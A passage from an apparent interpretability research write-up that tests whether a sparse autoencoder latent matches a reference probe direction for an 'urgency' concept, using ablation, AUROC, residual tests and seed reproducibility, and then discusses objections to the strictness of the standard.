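The whole interval must meet the requirement for a test to count as passed. The second reference passes every test, so the standard is achievable for this concept. The latent is aligned and co-active with the known direction and equally accurate, but their effects are not interchangeable. We would have missed this difference if we had measured only the model's judgement of urgency.

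We then remove the whole component along the latent's decoder direction, as we did for the reference. The effect on advice is now 17 points. The gap from the reference is $-1$, with an interval of $-2.4$ to 0.4, so the decoder direction passes the test that the latent failed. The latent failed because its activation makes up only part of the component along its decoder direction.

The residual test gives the same result. After we remove the latent's contribution from the reference, the reference's AUROC falls from 0.96 to 0.74, and ablating it still changes the advice by 7 points. When we instead remove the reference's contribution from the latent, the latent's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.54, and ablating it changes the advice by 0.6 points, with an interval of $-0.5$ to 1.7. The reference therefore contains almost all of the information in the latent, along with some that the latent lacks.

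We then search five SAEs of the same size, trained from other seeds, and four contain a latent that passes the same tests. We also search three SAEs with four times as many latents. None has a latent that passes, because these SAEs split the concept between two latents, one for medical emergencies and one for deadlines.

A fair report would say: "In most SAEs of this size, one latent points along our urgency direction, responds to the same messages and classifies them equally well. Removing it has about two thirds of the direction's effect on advice to act immediately." It would also mention the larger SAEs, but it could not claim that the SAE had rediscovered the urgency direction.

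### Is the standard too strict?

Two probes for the same concept may fail to match each other. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports a cosine of at most 0.20 between orientation probes trained on two datasets. Probes trained on the same data can also differ in effect. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples from the same source. Adding each probe's direction at the same calibrated strength shifted the model's own judgement of deception by 1.53, 0.56 and 0.13 times the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. It would make no sense to require a latent to match one of these probes more closely than the other probes do.

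The second reference in step 3 handles this by lowering the ceiling wherever references disagree. But a low ceiling also makes the test easier to pass. If two references have a cosine of 0.20 and the null is 0.15, almost any score would look acceptable, and the right verdict is that the reference is too poorly defined for a comparison. For probes, we should also check whether the references agree using the covariance-weighted cosine. It predicted how well probes worked on other data much better than the ordinary cosine did, both in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) and in the work of Ying and colleagues.

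Another objection is that the probe isn't the ground truth, so a latent that disagrees with it may represent the concept better. *Probing the Probes* (2025) does not treat probe directions as the true concept directions. In its experiments, logistic regression separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts, because there were far more dimensions than examples. Many directions then fit the labels equally well.

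Tiwari and colleagues varied the penalty on a logistic truth probe. Its training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but the latents with the largest weights changed. At the strongest penalty, the top 30 had an overlap of only 0.07 with the top 30 from the unpenalised probe (shared latents divided by all latents in either set). A latent could therefore match one of these probes but not another with nearly the same training accuracy.

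This objection is right about what a failure means, because the protocol tests whether a latent matches a particular reference, not whether either one captures the concept. If a latent is more accurate than the reference on new data, the report should include that result. Someone who wants to replace the probe can use a one-sided version of the equivalence test, which requires only that the latent isn't worse by more than the margin. A more accurate latent can pass this test even if it doesn't match the probe.

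A looser match is also enough for many uses. Someone building a monitor needs a latent that is accurate on the text the monitor will see, and doesn't need it to steer the model. Someone who wants to steer the model needs a latent with the right effects and few side effects, regardless of its cosine similarity to the probe or contrast direction. If they will only use one SAE, it matters little to either of them whether the latent reappears in SAEs trained with other seeds, but it matters a great deal for the claim that SAEs find the model's own concepts, because a latent that appears in one run out of five may depend more on the seed than on the model.
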